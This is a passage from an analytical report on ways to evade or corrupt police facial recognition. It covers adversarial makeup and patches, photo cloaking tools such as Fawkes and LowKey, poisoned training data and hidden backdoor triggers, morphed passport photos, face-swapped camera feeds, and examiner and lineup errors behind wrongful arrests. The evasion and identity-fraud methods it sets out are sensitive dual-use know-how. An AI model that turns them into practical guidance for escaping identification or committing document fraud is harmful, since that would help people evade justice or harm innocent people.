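They also report that three spoof detectors accepted about 80% to 96% of the blended frames as a live person. But the detectors also accepted about 90% to 95% of the laptop pictures without a reflection, which were photographs of a screen too, so these results are weak evidence about the reflection's effect. The attack needs a transparent surface between the face and the camera. That could work at an unattended kiosk, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka name as a target, but not on a pavement.

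### From the laboratory to the street

The tests on real people are small. Ten people wore PadvFace, and 20 took part in each of the makeup and face paint studies. None of the 20 people in computed makeup appears to have set off the seven-frame alert. Even if the true alert rate were 14%, about one in 20 experiments of this size would produce no alerts (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Nobody in the makeup study was over 28, so it can't show whether the makeup works as well on older faces.

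Distance reduces the detail a camera records. If a face 15 centimetres wide fills 40 pixels, a glasses rim half a centimetre thick is only one or two pixels across, too few to show a detailed pattern. Wei and colleagues add that lenses, sensor noise, colour processing and video compression all degrade a pattern, and that early patches lost much of their effect after realistic capture. A distant, blurred face is harder to match anyway, so someone wearing a pattern in the street may escape recognition even if the pattern has no effect.

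To help separate these effects, Guetta and colleagues used random makeup as a control, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues used random paint. Zheng and colleagues compared their sticker with AdvHat and with a bare forehead, but their main results include no blank sticker of the same size, so part of the fall from 0.92 to 0.31 may come just from covering the forehead.

Claudel and colleagues at Cranfield University included a random patch in digital tests of software that recognises people by their whole body across several cameras. They measured mean average precision, a percentage that is high when pictures of the right person appear near the top of the results.

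| Patch on the person | Network the attacker knew | Network the attacker had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Computed | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Computed to look natural | 5% | 43% |

The conspicuous patch worked equally well on both networks, but the natural-looking one lost most of its effect on the unfamiliar network because the need to look natural left the program with fewer patterns to choose from. Making the patch three times smaller also weakened it, and precision recovered from 0.3% to 60%. These results are for bodies in stored pictures, so the exact figures don't apply to faces, but anyone who wants a small, inconspicuous pattern that works on unknown software has the same trade-off.

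Studies differ widely on how often a disguise designed against one face recognition network works against another. In the *FACESEC* tests, stickers computed on a substitute network almost never prevented recognition, whereas Guetta and colleagues' makeup nearly always did. The two studies used different systems and thresholds, and makeup can alter several parts of the face at once.

Zheng and colleagues tested transfer to other networks only for impersonation. The sticker raised the score against the chosen stranger by 0.21 on ArcFace, and by about half as much (0.08, 0.12 and 0.10) on three networks it wasn't designed for. This shows the networks share some weaknesses, but a product with a strict threshold might still reject the impersonator.

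How noticeable these items are is still mostly a matter of opinion. Zheng and colleagues left the question for later because they found the attack's performance "far from satisfactory" even without considering it. Guetta and colleagues measured the colourfulness of their computed makeup at 2.64 and their random makeup at 2.85, so the computed makeup wasn't more colourful, but nobody asked passers-by or guards whether they noticed it. Wei and colleagues say that researchers usually judge noticeability by a pattern's size or smoothness, which doesn't capture what people find suspicious. They also ask for shared tests with several cameras and changing light, because a result from one device is weak evidence about another.

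None of these experiments tested a face search product that police use. Bedfordshire Police funded the Cranfield research, but Claudel and colleagues ran it on publicly available neural networks and stored images. Police products may resist these patterns better or worse than the research models, and their accuracy on undisguised faces doesn't show which. In the face paint study, IResNet18 and the FaceNet network trained on VGGFace2 were almost equally accurate on bare faces, at 100% and 99.5%. With the same paint on the same people, they scored 97.2% and 48.7%.

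## Tampering with stored photographs, models and video feeds

Instead of changing how their face looks, an attacker can alter the stored photographs, the neural network or the video on its way from the camera. These changes are digital, so unlike a computed pattern that someone wears, they don't have to survive printing, poor light or being recorded by a camera. Most of them require access that a passer-by doesn't have, but people can alter the photographs they post online themselves.

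### Cloaking photographs before posting them

Some companies copy photographs from the web and sell police a search engine built on them. The best known is Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion online photos by 2020. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a program that makes small changes, which they call a cloak, to a person's photographs before the person posts them.

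Fawkes looks for a stranger whose embeddings are very different from the user's. It then adjusts the pixels of each of the user's photographs to solve this problem:

minimise ‖f(x + c) − f(t)‖, while the visible change to x stays below ρ

Here f is a face recognition network, x is the user's photograph, c is the cloak and t is a photograph of the stranger. The double bars denote the distance between two embeddings. The limit ρ was 0.007 on a scale of visible difference where 0 means two pictures are identical.

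If Alice cloaks her photographs and Clearview copies them, its software stores embeddings close to a stranger's. When police later search with an ordinary street camera frame of Alice, its embedding is far from the stored ones, so the search should return someone else.

Shan and colleagues reported that cloaks prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, even when the company used a different network from the one that computed the cloak. They also tested three commercial services, but only on one co-author, uploading 50 cloaked photographs and searching with 32 unaltered ones. An ordinary cloak prevented recognition in 100% of searches on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and 0% on Face++. A cloak computed on a network trained to resist small changes prevented recognition in every search on all three.

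People can't cloak every picture of themselves, since friends, employers and news sites post some of them. They also can't cloak a mugshot, because the police take it.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) criticised the Fawkes tests for assuming that a company trains its network on each person's photographs. Large systems usually use an already trained network and store the embeddings it produces. Their tool, *LowKey*, alters each photograph so that its embedding moves away from its original position. It computes the alteration on four networks at once and accounts for the face detection and alignment that come before the comparison.

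To test it, they altered the stored photographs of 100 of the 530 people in a collection. The Amazon test also included many photographs of strangers. The table shows how often each service found the right person from an unaltered picture.

| Stored photographs | Amazon, first result | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
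| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The top-50 column is the closest to a police search in which an examiner reviews a ranked list. By that measure, Fawkes gave almost no protection, while LowKey hid nearly everyone. This is strong evidence that LowKey worked against the commercial software of 2021, but we can't tell from it whether the same altered photographs would fool later versions.

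### Searching old photographs with new software

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaking can't provide lasting protection. A user has to cloak a photograph before posting it and can't change the cloak once a company has copied the picture. The company can then wait for a better facial recognition network and run it on the old copies.

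They tested this on about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they treated about 70% of one celebrity's pictures as "posted" and altered all of those, and the software then tried to recognise that person in the rest. They repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially reduced accuracy only on the network its designers had used to compute its changes to photographs. An April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate on the network it targeted and also worked against several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, which had been published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that researchers had adapted to faces. OpenAI had published CLIP, an image model, in the same month that LowKey appeared.

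Updating the cloak doesn't restore protection. When half of a person's photographs had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the network that the new cloak was designed to defeat made errors in only 6% of searches.

A company that doesn't want to wait can train its network to ignore the cloaks. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so the company can use them to make altered copies of ordinary photographs for training. With one standard network, the error rate was 55% to 77% for people who had altered their pictures and 8% for everyone else. After Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained the network on altered and unaltered pictures of the same people, users of the tools were no harder to recognise than the average person.

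They also trained a program that detected altered photographs with about 99.8% accuracy. A company could discard those pictures and keep any unaltered ones. Police could also use such a program to single out people who try to hide.

A tool could add a secret random element for each user, so that training on one person's cloaks would not help defeat another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem, and a company could still wait for a better network.

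Their experiments used clean, already aligned photographs with only one person trying to hide at a time, which made recognition easier than in practice. But they counted only the first result, whereas police might look at 50. In the main tests, they also assumed that the person had altered every stored picture. A single unaltered picture greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have unaltered pictures online. A company could also ignore everything posted after the first cloaking tools appeared.

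The argument requires only that some future network will recognise faces despite an old cloak, which is likely while the software keeps improving. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against this kind of search. They also worry that cloaking leaves some people worse off by leading them to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

### Newer tests of altered photographs

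In 2026 tests, the older tools Fawkes and LowKey still protected some photographs, but unreliably. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared them with its own filters, which imitate Instagram filters while hiding the face from recognition software. The table shows how often three openly available networks matched an altered photograph to its original, so a lower number means better protection.

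| Alteration | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Black-and-white filter, computed on ArcFace | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| Black-and-white filter, computed on ArcFace and VGGFace2 | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

This is a severe test because the software compares two copies of the same picture. When the software compared different pictures of the same person, LowKey did as well as the filters computed on two networks, and Fawkes did worse. Protection was weaker when both pictures had the same filter, but this matters less for a police search because a street camera's picture would have no filter.

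Lagogiannis and colleagues also investigated why few people regularly use these tools, although Fawkes had nearly a million downloads. They showed altered photographs to 630 people, who found the black-and-white filter the most acceptable, even though it changed the picture the most, and LowKey's faint distortions among the least acceptable. But participants rated only the version computed on ArcFace alone, which gives little protection against the other two networks, so the study doesn't show that people would accept the version that protects them better.

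A second problem is how researchers measure protection. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods for altering photographs. None of the testing procedures they could read for methods published after 2021 aligned the face before comparing it, which real systems do. Many tests shrank the whole photograph instead, which samples the altered pixels differently.

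To measure the difference, they ran the same altered photographs through both procedures. They used a standard attack, which spreads its changes over the whole picture, and their own earlier attack, which concentrates them on the face. They also recomputed both attacks to allow for alignment. The table shows how often the alterations prevented a match.

| Attack and networks tested | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Recomputed, aligned face |
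|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, four older networks | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Concentrated, four older networks | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Standard, three newer networks | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Concentrated, three newer networks | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

On the commercial service Face++, the standard attack prevented a match about 13% of the time, compared with 72% in the whole-photograph test. The change of network may explain part of that gap. The recomputed attacks were much stronger, so alignment alone does not defeat photo alteration. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not test Fawkes or LowKey, and LowKey already accounted for alignment in 2021.

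Someone who copies a cloaked photograph can try to remove the added noise. According to *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025), diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, are effective at this. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes the cloaking tool Fawkes as weak against common changes to an image. An embedding made from a cloaked photograph can still identify a person. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers rebuilt faces from such embeddings, and a small recognition network often accepted them.

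### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

When a search engine uses a network that has already been trained, cloaking changes only the gallery of stored photographs. Cloaking is often called poisoning, but the Belfer report uses that term for attacks that corrupt the network itself. Kilany and Mahfouz note that such attacks often occur when the attacker has access to the training database.

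A poisoned network may fail to learn certain faces. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a test in which researchers altered only the training photographs of the people they wanted to protect. The resulting network recognised those people 8% of the time. This works only if a developer trains the network on those people's altered pictures, and a police supplier normally trains its network on other people's faces.

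A hidden trigger, also called a back door, is more selective. The attacker adds a few altered pictures to the training data so that the network learns to report a particular identity whenever a particular object appears. *FoggySight* describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the trigger was a specific pair of glasses. These glasses work because the altered data trained the network to respond to them, whereas the computed glasses in the Belfer report exploit weaknesses that a network already has.

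An attacker could try to reach a police supplier's training data by posting pictures where the supplier collects them, or with an employee's help. A passer-by has no reliable way to do either. The trigger in the experiment also led the network to identify a face it had learned in training. To avoid a watchlist match, the wearer would need a trigger that moves their embedding away from their own mugshot, which the network may never have seen. The experiment doesn't show that this would work.

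These results come from laboratories and don't show whether anyone has poisoned a police system. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that it has never happened, because a network with a hidden trigger can work normally until someone uses the trigger. An insider who can edit the gallery could more easily delete a photograph or change the name attached to it.

### Identity photographs that two people can share

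A morphed photograph blends two faces into one picture that resembles both people. A wanted man's accomplice with a clean record could apply for a passport using a blended picture of them both, and the wanted man could then travel on it under the accomplice's name.

The similarity formula shows why this can work. Let s be the similarity between the two people's embeddings. If the embedding of the blended picture pointed exactly halfway between them, its similarity to each would be:

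√((1 + s) / 2)

For two strangers with a similarity of 0, this gives about 0.71, so a gate with a threshold of 0.45 would accept both of them. No single picture can score higher for both people at once, and a real blend would usually score lower because averaging two pictures doesn't average their embeddings. A threshold above 0.71 would stop any such blend of these two people, but it would also reject many honest travellers, including men who have grown or shaved off a beard since their passport photograph.

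The risk from blended photographs is greatest where applicants supply their own pictures, as they may for passports, visas or driving licences. A blended picture is unlikely to enter a mugshot gallery, because the police take those pictures themselves. It also doesn't protect a wanted man from live facial recognition if his mugshot is on the watchlist, because the system compares his real face with the mugshot.

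Police could come across a morph when they search passport photographs with a picture from a crime scene. The blended photograph might appear near the top of the results under the accomplice's name, which would send officers to the wrong person, though possibly one who knows the right one. Kilany and Mahfouz note that governments also use face verification to stop people from obtaining several documents under different names. If the passport office already holds a photograph of the wanted man, such a check might match it to the new application and expose the fraud.

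### Replacing the face in a video feed

An attacker who controls the video can change the face after the camera has recorded it. Jake Moore, who works for the security company ESET, demonstrated this at a busy London railway station. eGospodarka's *Czy można ukraść rysy twarzy?* (2026), a Polish news article from April, reports that he had the operators' consent to connect face recognition software to the station's cameras, and that British police use the same software.

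With an unaltered feed, the software picked Moore out of the crowd and alerted security staff by radio. He then used a face-swapping program to put the actor Tom Cruise's face over his own in real time, before the video reached the recognition software. The software no longer found a match, and no alarm went off.

The article concludes that a widely available tool and one still photograph are enough to fool advanced systems, but it leaves out the hardest part, getting into the feed. Moore had permission, whereas a wanted person would have to break into the camera network or recruit someone who works there. Anyone with that much access might find it easier to switch the camera off. ESET sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about such attacks. The article also doesn't report how many times Moore ran the test.

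The demonstration still shows that accurate matching software doesn't help if someone has replaced the picture it receives. A swapped face would also mislead staff watching the altered video, though not an officer standing beside the man. If the system saves a copy of the video before the swap, investigators can search it later and find his real face.

The risk is higher when people send in video from their own devices. eGospodarka reports that Moore also opened a bank account for a person who didn't exist, using an altered picture of his passport and an AI-generated face. He supplied the images himself, so he didn't need access to anyone else's cameras.

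## The people who check a match

When police search stored photographs, a person usually decides what to do with the result. An examiner picks a candidate from the software's list, a detective follows up the name, and a witness may look at the candidate's photograph among others. The software crops out most of the hair, but people rely heavily on hair when they compare unfamiliar faces. A haircut that barely lowers a similarity score can therefore convince an examiner or a witness that two pictures show different people. Glasses with a computed pattern may mislead a network while a friend still recognises the wearer at once.

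### From the ranked list to the lineup

A New York Times (2025) report on a wrongful arrest describes how the New York Police Department (NYPD) runs a facial recognition search. An investigator uploads a still from a video, the software finds the most similar mugshots, and an examiner chooses the best one. The examiner reports that person as a "possible match", with a warning that this alone is not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Detectives often look for further evidence by showing a witness a photo lineup. A lineup in the United States usually has six photos, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent.

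The examiner's job is hard because the software has already selected the people who look most like the probe image. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, a July 2026 study, reviews earlier tests of examiners. In one, professional examiners compared a face with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of over a million, and were correct about 70% of the time. In another, better software made the task harder, because the strangers on its lists looked more like the person sought. In a third, examiners made more false matches and found the right person less often when the list was longer.

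These results matter to someone whose disguise only lowers his place on the list. If he falls from first to fortieth, the examiner has 39 strangers to consider before reaching him and may settle on one of them. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a Michigan State Police examiner chose him from ninth place on a list of 243 candidates.

Experience doesn't seem to improve face matching much. The psychologists Noyes and Jenkins, who studied disguise, cite research in which trained passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better than students, and officers with up to 20 years in the job did no better than new ones. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* reports that German federal police officers also make errors and differ widely in ability.

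### Disguise against strangers and friends

Noyes and Jenkins (2019), in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, photographed 26 volunteers who had tried to look unlike their own work photograph. They also tried to look like two other people, one who resembled them and one chosen at random. The volunteers could use wigs, makeup, beards and new hairstyles, but not hats, scarves or masks, which a passport officer would ask them to remove. The researchers supplied props and offered £50 for the best disguise of each kind.

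Three groups of 30 people then looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same person. The loss in the last column is how many percentage points accuracy fell when a person had disguised themselves to avoid recognition.

| Viewers | Accuracy, no disguise | Accuracy, all disguises | Loss from avoiding recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who didn't expect disguises | 95% | 77% | 35 points |
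| Strangers who knew about the disguises | 95% | 81% | 28 points |
| Friends and colleagues | 99% | 94% | 11 points |

Warning the strangers made no reliable difference. Friends and colleagues saw through almost all the attempts to look like someone else, but they still failed to recognise some people who were only trying to avoid recognition. Noyes and Jenkins say avoiding recognition is easier than impersonation for the same reason as with software. Dyeing your hair makes you look less like your usual self, but it helps you impersonate someone only if the new colour matches theirs.

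Familiarity helps because a friend has seen the face with different hair, in different light and at different ages, and so knows how much it varies. A stranger with one photograph can't tell whether a difference means a new haircut or a different person. Earlier research also found that people recognise unfamiliar faces largely by outer features such as hair, and familiar faces mainly by the eyes, nose and mouth, which are hard to change without surgery.

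The viewers had good photographs and no time limit, so an officer glancing at a passer-by would probably do worse. But the volunteers had up to six weeks to prepare, which few people have before an unplanned crime.

Noyes, Parde and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing through disguise*, gave the same pairs to a neural network, with a threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000. It judged every undisguised pair correctly and rejected every impersonation. But when people had disguised themselves to avoid recognition, it failed to match two photos of the same person about half the time.

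That is a much bigger effect than a beard alone had in the Notre Dame tests, and it shows that several changes at once can push a score below a threshold. But the network dated from 2016 and was trained on about half a million pictures, compared with 12 million for the one in the later beard study. The test also compared pairs of photographs, so it doesn't show whether the right photograph would still have come near the top of a ranked list.

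Averaging the embeddings of 20 ordinary pictures of each volunteer raised accuracy on these pairs to 65%, but the network confused similar-looking people more often. Training it to distinguish each volunteer from all the others raised accuracy to about 72% and largely avoided that problem. Disguise therefore works less well for a wanted man whom the police have photographed many times than for one with a single old mugshot.

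### People with exceptional face memory

Some people, called super-recognisers, are far better than average at remembering or matching faces. London's Metropolitan Police recruits them from among its officers. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues tested four of these officers in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (2016), and all performed well above normal levels on both clear and degraded pictures. Four people are too few to show how reliable a unit of super-recognisers is, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large advantage.

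Covering part of the face still makes their work harder. *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition* (Noyes, Davis and colleagues, 2021) compared 102 super-recognisers with two same-sized groups of ordinary people. Masks and sunglasses lowered accuracy in all three groups, but the super-recognisers still did best. In an earlier experiment by Davis and Tamonyte, with a more realistic delay, people watched a one-minute video and tried to pick the person out of a lineup at least a week later. Super-recognisers again did better, but accuracy was lowest when the person in the video had worn a balaclava.

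Ordinary people often make mistakes when matching strangers' faces, even with nothing covered. In *Face masks and fake masks*, Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024) showed 79 volunteers pairs of strangers' faces from two difficult tests. The volunteers were right 69% of the time when both faces were uncovered, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 62% when a drawn-on mask hid the lower half of one face, and it fell just as far when the researchers cut that half out of the picture. The loss therefore comes from the missing features, and the mask itself doesn't seem to distract people.

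### Silicone masks

A realistic silicone mask covers the whole head and has the skin texture, and sometimes the hair, of a different person. It should also defeat facial recognition software, since it replaces the features the software compares. A person looking at it may not realise it is a mask.

*Hyper-realistic face masks* reports experiments in which 280 people saw someone wearing such a mask, either in photographs or in person outdoors. Two of them mentioned the mask without prompting, and three more did so after a hint. All five had seen the wearer in person from five metres away, the closer of the two distances tested.

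*Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* made the mask easier to spot by having the wearer stand two metres away, roughly as at passport control, while the viewer answered questions. Only 13% of viewers mentioned the mask unprompted, and 11% of the rest did so after a prompt, so about 77% had still not noticed it. When the researchers asked outright whether the traveller was wearing a mask, 10% said no. Direct questions therefore work much better than general alertness, but a border officer rarely has a reason to ask.

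The masks were less useful for passing as a particular person. Viewers accepted the wearer as matching someone else's photograph only 8% of the time.

Criminals have used these masks. *More human than human* counts dozens of cases, and *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection* describes some in which police looked for a suspect of the wrong age or race. In another incident, a masked passenger boarded an international flight. If police use a photo of a masked person to search a gallery, an examiner who doesn't notice the mask may pick out an innocent person who resembles it.

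### Photo lineups after a large search

In the July 2026 study, researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology tested whether searching a larger gallery makes a witness more likely to choose an innocent person. They used mugshots of Black men from MORPH and chose eight men to play the culprit. For each culprit, they used ArcFace to search galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 pictures for the most similar picture of a different man.

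Each of these strangers took the suspect's place in a six-picture lineup, and another lineup contained the real culprit. All the lineups for a given culprit used the same five fillers. These were the 21st to 25th most similar people in the 5,000-picture gallery, so they looked somewhat like him but less than the software's top choice did.

The witnesses were 104 Notre Dame students, who each saw lineups for six culprits. To learn a face, a student held one photograph and sorted eight others into two piles, four of the same man and four of other men, until the piles were right. After a short break, the student looked at the six lineup pictures one at a time and said whether each showed the man. About half the students saw lineups containing the real culprit, and the other half saw lineups from the largest gallery.

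| Suspect in the lineup | Similarity to the culprit | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit himself | Same man | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest stranger among 500 | 0.18 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest stranger among 5,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest stranger among 24,000 | 0.41 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Choosing nobody is the right answer in the last three rows. The paper's separate accuracy figures are about a point lower in three of the four lineups. With the largest gallery, students chose the innocent suspect more than twice as often. Among students who chose someone, 20% chose him with the smaller galleries and 32% with the largest. Random choices among six pictures would land on him about 17% of the time, so his resemblance to the culprit was leading students to choose him.

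The resemblance doesn't explain all of the fall in correct rejections. Their share was about 20 points lower with the 24,000-picture gallery than with the 5,000-picture gallery, and an increase in filler choices made up about eight of those points. That increase could be due to chance or to differences between the two halves of the experiment, which used partly different culprits and students.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. Students who chose someone rated their confidence from 1 to 10, averaging 6.2 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and the middle one was statistically reliable. Confidence was highest when the real culprit was in the lineup, averaging 7.5 among all students who chose someone, including those who chose a filler.

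The study used only eight culprits, all Black men, and its witnesses were students who had looked at a photograph minutes earlier, so the percentages may not apply to a frightened witness weeks after a crime. No examiner chose the suspects, although the researchers doubt that an examiner would have changed the result. They expect a stronger effect with police galleries, which are much larger. The Robert Williams search, for example, covered 49 million pictures.

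A culprit who keeps his own photograph off the list therefore endangers someone else, because the software still ranks a stranger first and a witness may then pick that stranger.

The researchers also noticed the effect of hair, but only informally. In the sorting exercise, students often hesitated when the first photograph showed a man with braids and another showed him with a buzz cut, and sometimes they put a genuine picture of him in the wrong pile. The researchers didn't count how often this happened or compare it with pictures in which the hair stayed the same, and they saw it in the sorting, not in the lineups. The observation agrees with the earlier finding that people use hair to recognise strangers. The researchers ask whether police should tell witnesses to concentrate on bone structure and let them practise on another lineup first.

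### Braids, a beard and the wrong man

Sharing a hairstyle with a suspect can also make the wrong person look guilty. In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. In April the police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. Both men were Black and had a thick beard, a moustache and braids, but The New York Times found few other physical similarities.

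Williams's mugshot was in the gallery because police had arrested him over a fight a week before the incident. That case was also dismissed. An examiner picked him from the results of a search based on surveillance video. Detectives then put his picture in a lineup of six Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and the woman chose him. A detective wrote, "Confident it is him."

Making the fillers look alike was reasonable, since Williams would have stood out as the only man with braids. But photographs of faces don't show height or weight, the two details that should have ruled him out. The woman believed that the man, who had been making deliveries, worked for Amazon, but the police didn't ask the company. Phone data placed Williams about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and the case was dismissed in July.

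The police say that they never rely on facial recognition alone and that the woman's choice gave them grounds for the arrest. But she saw Williams's photograph only because of the search, so her choice was not independent of it. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented Williams, wrote in a letter that the department's Facial Identification Section had found no match in its photographs. Hours later, the detective nevertheless recorded a possible match, which according to the letter came from a different unit in the Intelligence Division.

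The beard may have influenced the software as well as the people, since two strangers are more likely to be falsely matched if both have heavy beards. But the published accounts of the case don't include a similarity score, so how much the beard affected the software's choice is unknown.

Changeable features other than hair have also misled police. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and the victim had not mentioned a pregnancy. The software had matched the video to an old booking photo. Police then put an old driver's licence photograph in the lineup even though a newer one existed, and the victim chose the old one. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists further cases, including one in Orlando in August 2025. Such lists include only the errors that came to light and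 omit the total number of searches, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### When police edit the picture

Police can also change the face they search with. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 report from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, describes a case in which a camera in a New York shop recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. The picture was blurred and partly hidden, and a search returned nothing useful. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked a man from the results, and police later arrested him.

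NYPD training slides and interviews described other edits:

- Detectives replaced an open mouth with lips from a picture of a male model, and closed eyes with open ones found through Google.
- They mirrored the visible half of a face to fill in the missing half, or used software to build a three-dimensional model from an average face.
- They combined photographs of two people who looked alike into one face.

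Some of these edits could help police find a person who had turned away or covered part of their face, and one search with replaced eyes produced a possible match. But the network computes its embedding from the whole cropped image, including features that belong to somebody else, so the edited picture may score higher against a stranger than against the man in the video. An examiner who compares the candidates with the edited picture may repeat the mistake, which is why Flawed Face Data recommends comparing them with the original.

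Some departments also allowed searches with sketches drawn from a witness's description. In a 2013 test on a gallery of 10,000 pictures, the right person appeared among the top 200 candidates in only 4.1% to 6.7% of searches. The NYPD had tried sketches and concluded that they didn't work.

Department records show 2,878 arrests following possible matches between October 2011 and April 2017, and five misidentifications. The five include only mistakes that someone noticed and recorded. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the department doesn't tally how often its searches succeed or fail.

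### Rules for using a match

In 2019 Flawed Face Data found no rules on which pictures police could search with, and little guidance on how much further evidence they needed before an arrest. In one New York case, an officer texted a witness a single photograph with the question "Is this the guy…?", and the witness's yes was the only confirmation before the arrest. The Georgetown researchers called for a ban on searches using celebrity stand-ins or pasted features, and for two analysts to reach the same conclusion independently. They also wanted defence lawyers to receive the original picture, every edited version and the full list of candidates.

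Newer rules restrict lineups. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a lineup for a suspect identified by facial recognition unless other evidence supports the belief that this person committed the crime. Detroit has a similar rule, and The New York Times lists fingerprints, DNA and phone data as examples of evidence that would count. Detroit police settled with Robert Williams in 2024 over their use of the technology, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

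New York had no such requirement when its police arrested Trevis Williams. Under the Indiana rule, detectives would have needed evidence besides the search result before showing his photograph to the witness, and checking his phone records would have suggested he wasn't the culprit. But the rule also stops police from asking a witness to confirm a correct match when they have no other evidence. It applies only to the lineup, so it doesn't prevent detectives from searching with an edited picture.

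## Face recognition at stadiums, stations and other crowded places

At football matches and railway stations, police use live cameras and a watchlist to find wanted people before they leave, and an officer decides within moments whether to stop someone. Crowds make recognising faces harder for the software. They also give a person in disguise some cover, because hats, scarves and painted faces are common on match days. Several police forces have published results from scanning crowds, but almost all controlled measurements are of people who weren't trying to hide.

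### What a crowd does to the pictures

The UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), has run the most careful tests. Its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) used video from five days in summer 2022 when police were scanning shoppers in London and Cardiff. About 400 volunteers walked past the cameras among the crowd, roughly ten times each. NPL then replayed the video through NEC software, with the volunteers' photographs placed among 178,000 custody pictures. The software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks.

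Crowding lowered that figure. With up to 70 people a minute walking towards the camera, the software recognised volunteers on 91% of their walks, and with more than 70 it recognised them on 85%. On the busiest day, in Oxford Street, it recognised volunteers taller than 170 cm on 91% of their walks and shorter ones on 77%. Mansfield attributes this to taller people blocking the camera's view of shorter ones. Being short in a dense crowd therefore reduced the chance of recognition more than growing a beard would for most men.

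Distance and angle also affect recognition. In Cardiff the cameras failed in extreme heat, and the police put up a single replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in its video were smaller and less often turned toward the camera, and recognition dropped until NPL changed the settings to accept such faces.

An operator can't accept every face. The software has to return results within seconds while people are moving, so in a busy scene it may process only some of the faces or frames. Looser settings also let in poor images, which are more likely to match a stranger. When NPL loosened the settings for the London video, recognition rose from 85% to 89% and false matches rose from ten to twelve.

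Three years later the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran the same video through a rival product from the Israeli company Corsight. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports almost the same overall result, 89%, but the two products did badly on different days.

| Day in 2022 | People passing, estimated | NEC software | Corsight software |
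|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street | 24,000 in 7 hours | 90% | 84% |
| 14 July, Oxford Street | 35,000 in 8 hours | 91% | 91% |
| 16 July, Oxford Street | 38,000 in 8 hours | 83% | 85% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus | 28,000 in 7 hours | 89% | 93% |
| 13 August, Cardiff | 7,000 in 4.5 hours | 94% | 91% |

Corsight performed worst on one of the quieter days, so crowding alone can't explain its results. Someone trying to evade a camera can't predict from the size of the crowd how well a given product will perform.

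Some people are also consistently harder to recognise than others. Among volunteers aged 21 and over, Mansfield reports an average recognition rate of 90%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between people. If everyone had the same independent 90% chance of being recognised on each walk, ten walks each would produce a standard deviation of only about 9.5 points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10)). The extra spread means that the software repeatedly missed certain people, perhaps because of their height, their glasses or how they hold their heads. A second camera at the exit therefore helps less than the average suggests, because it will tend to miss the same people as the first.

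### Gates and bag searches

A venue may run several kinds of check, and a disguise affects each of them differently.

An open-street scan checks passers-by against a watchlist, and they may not know that it is happening.

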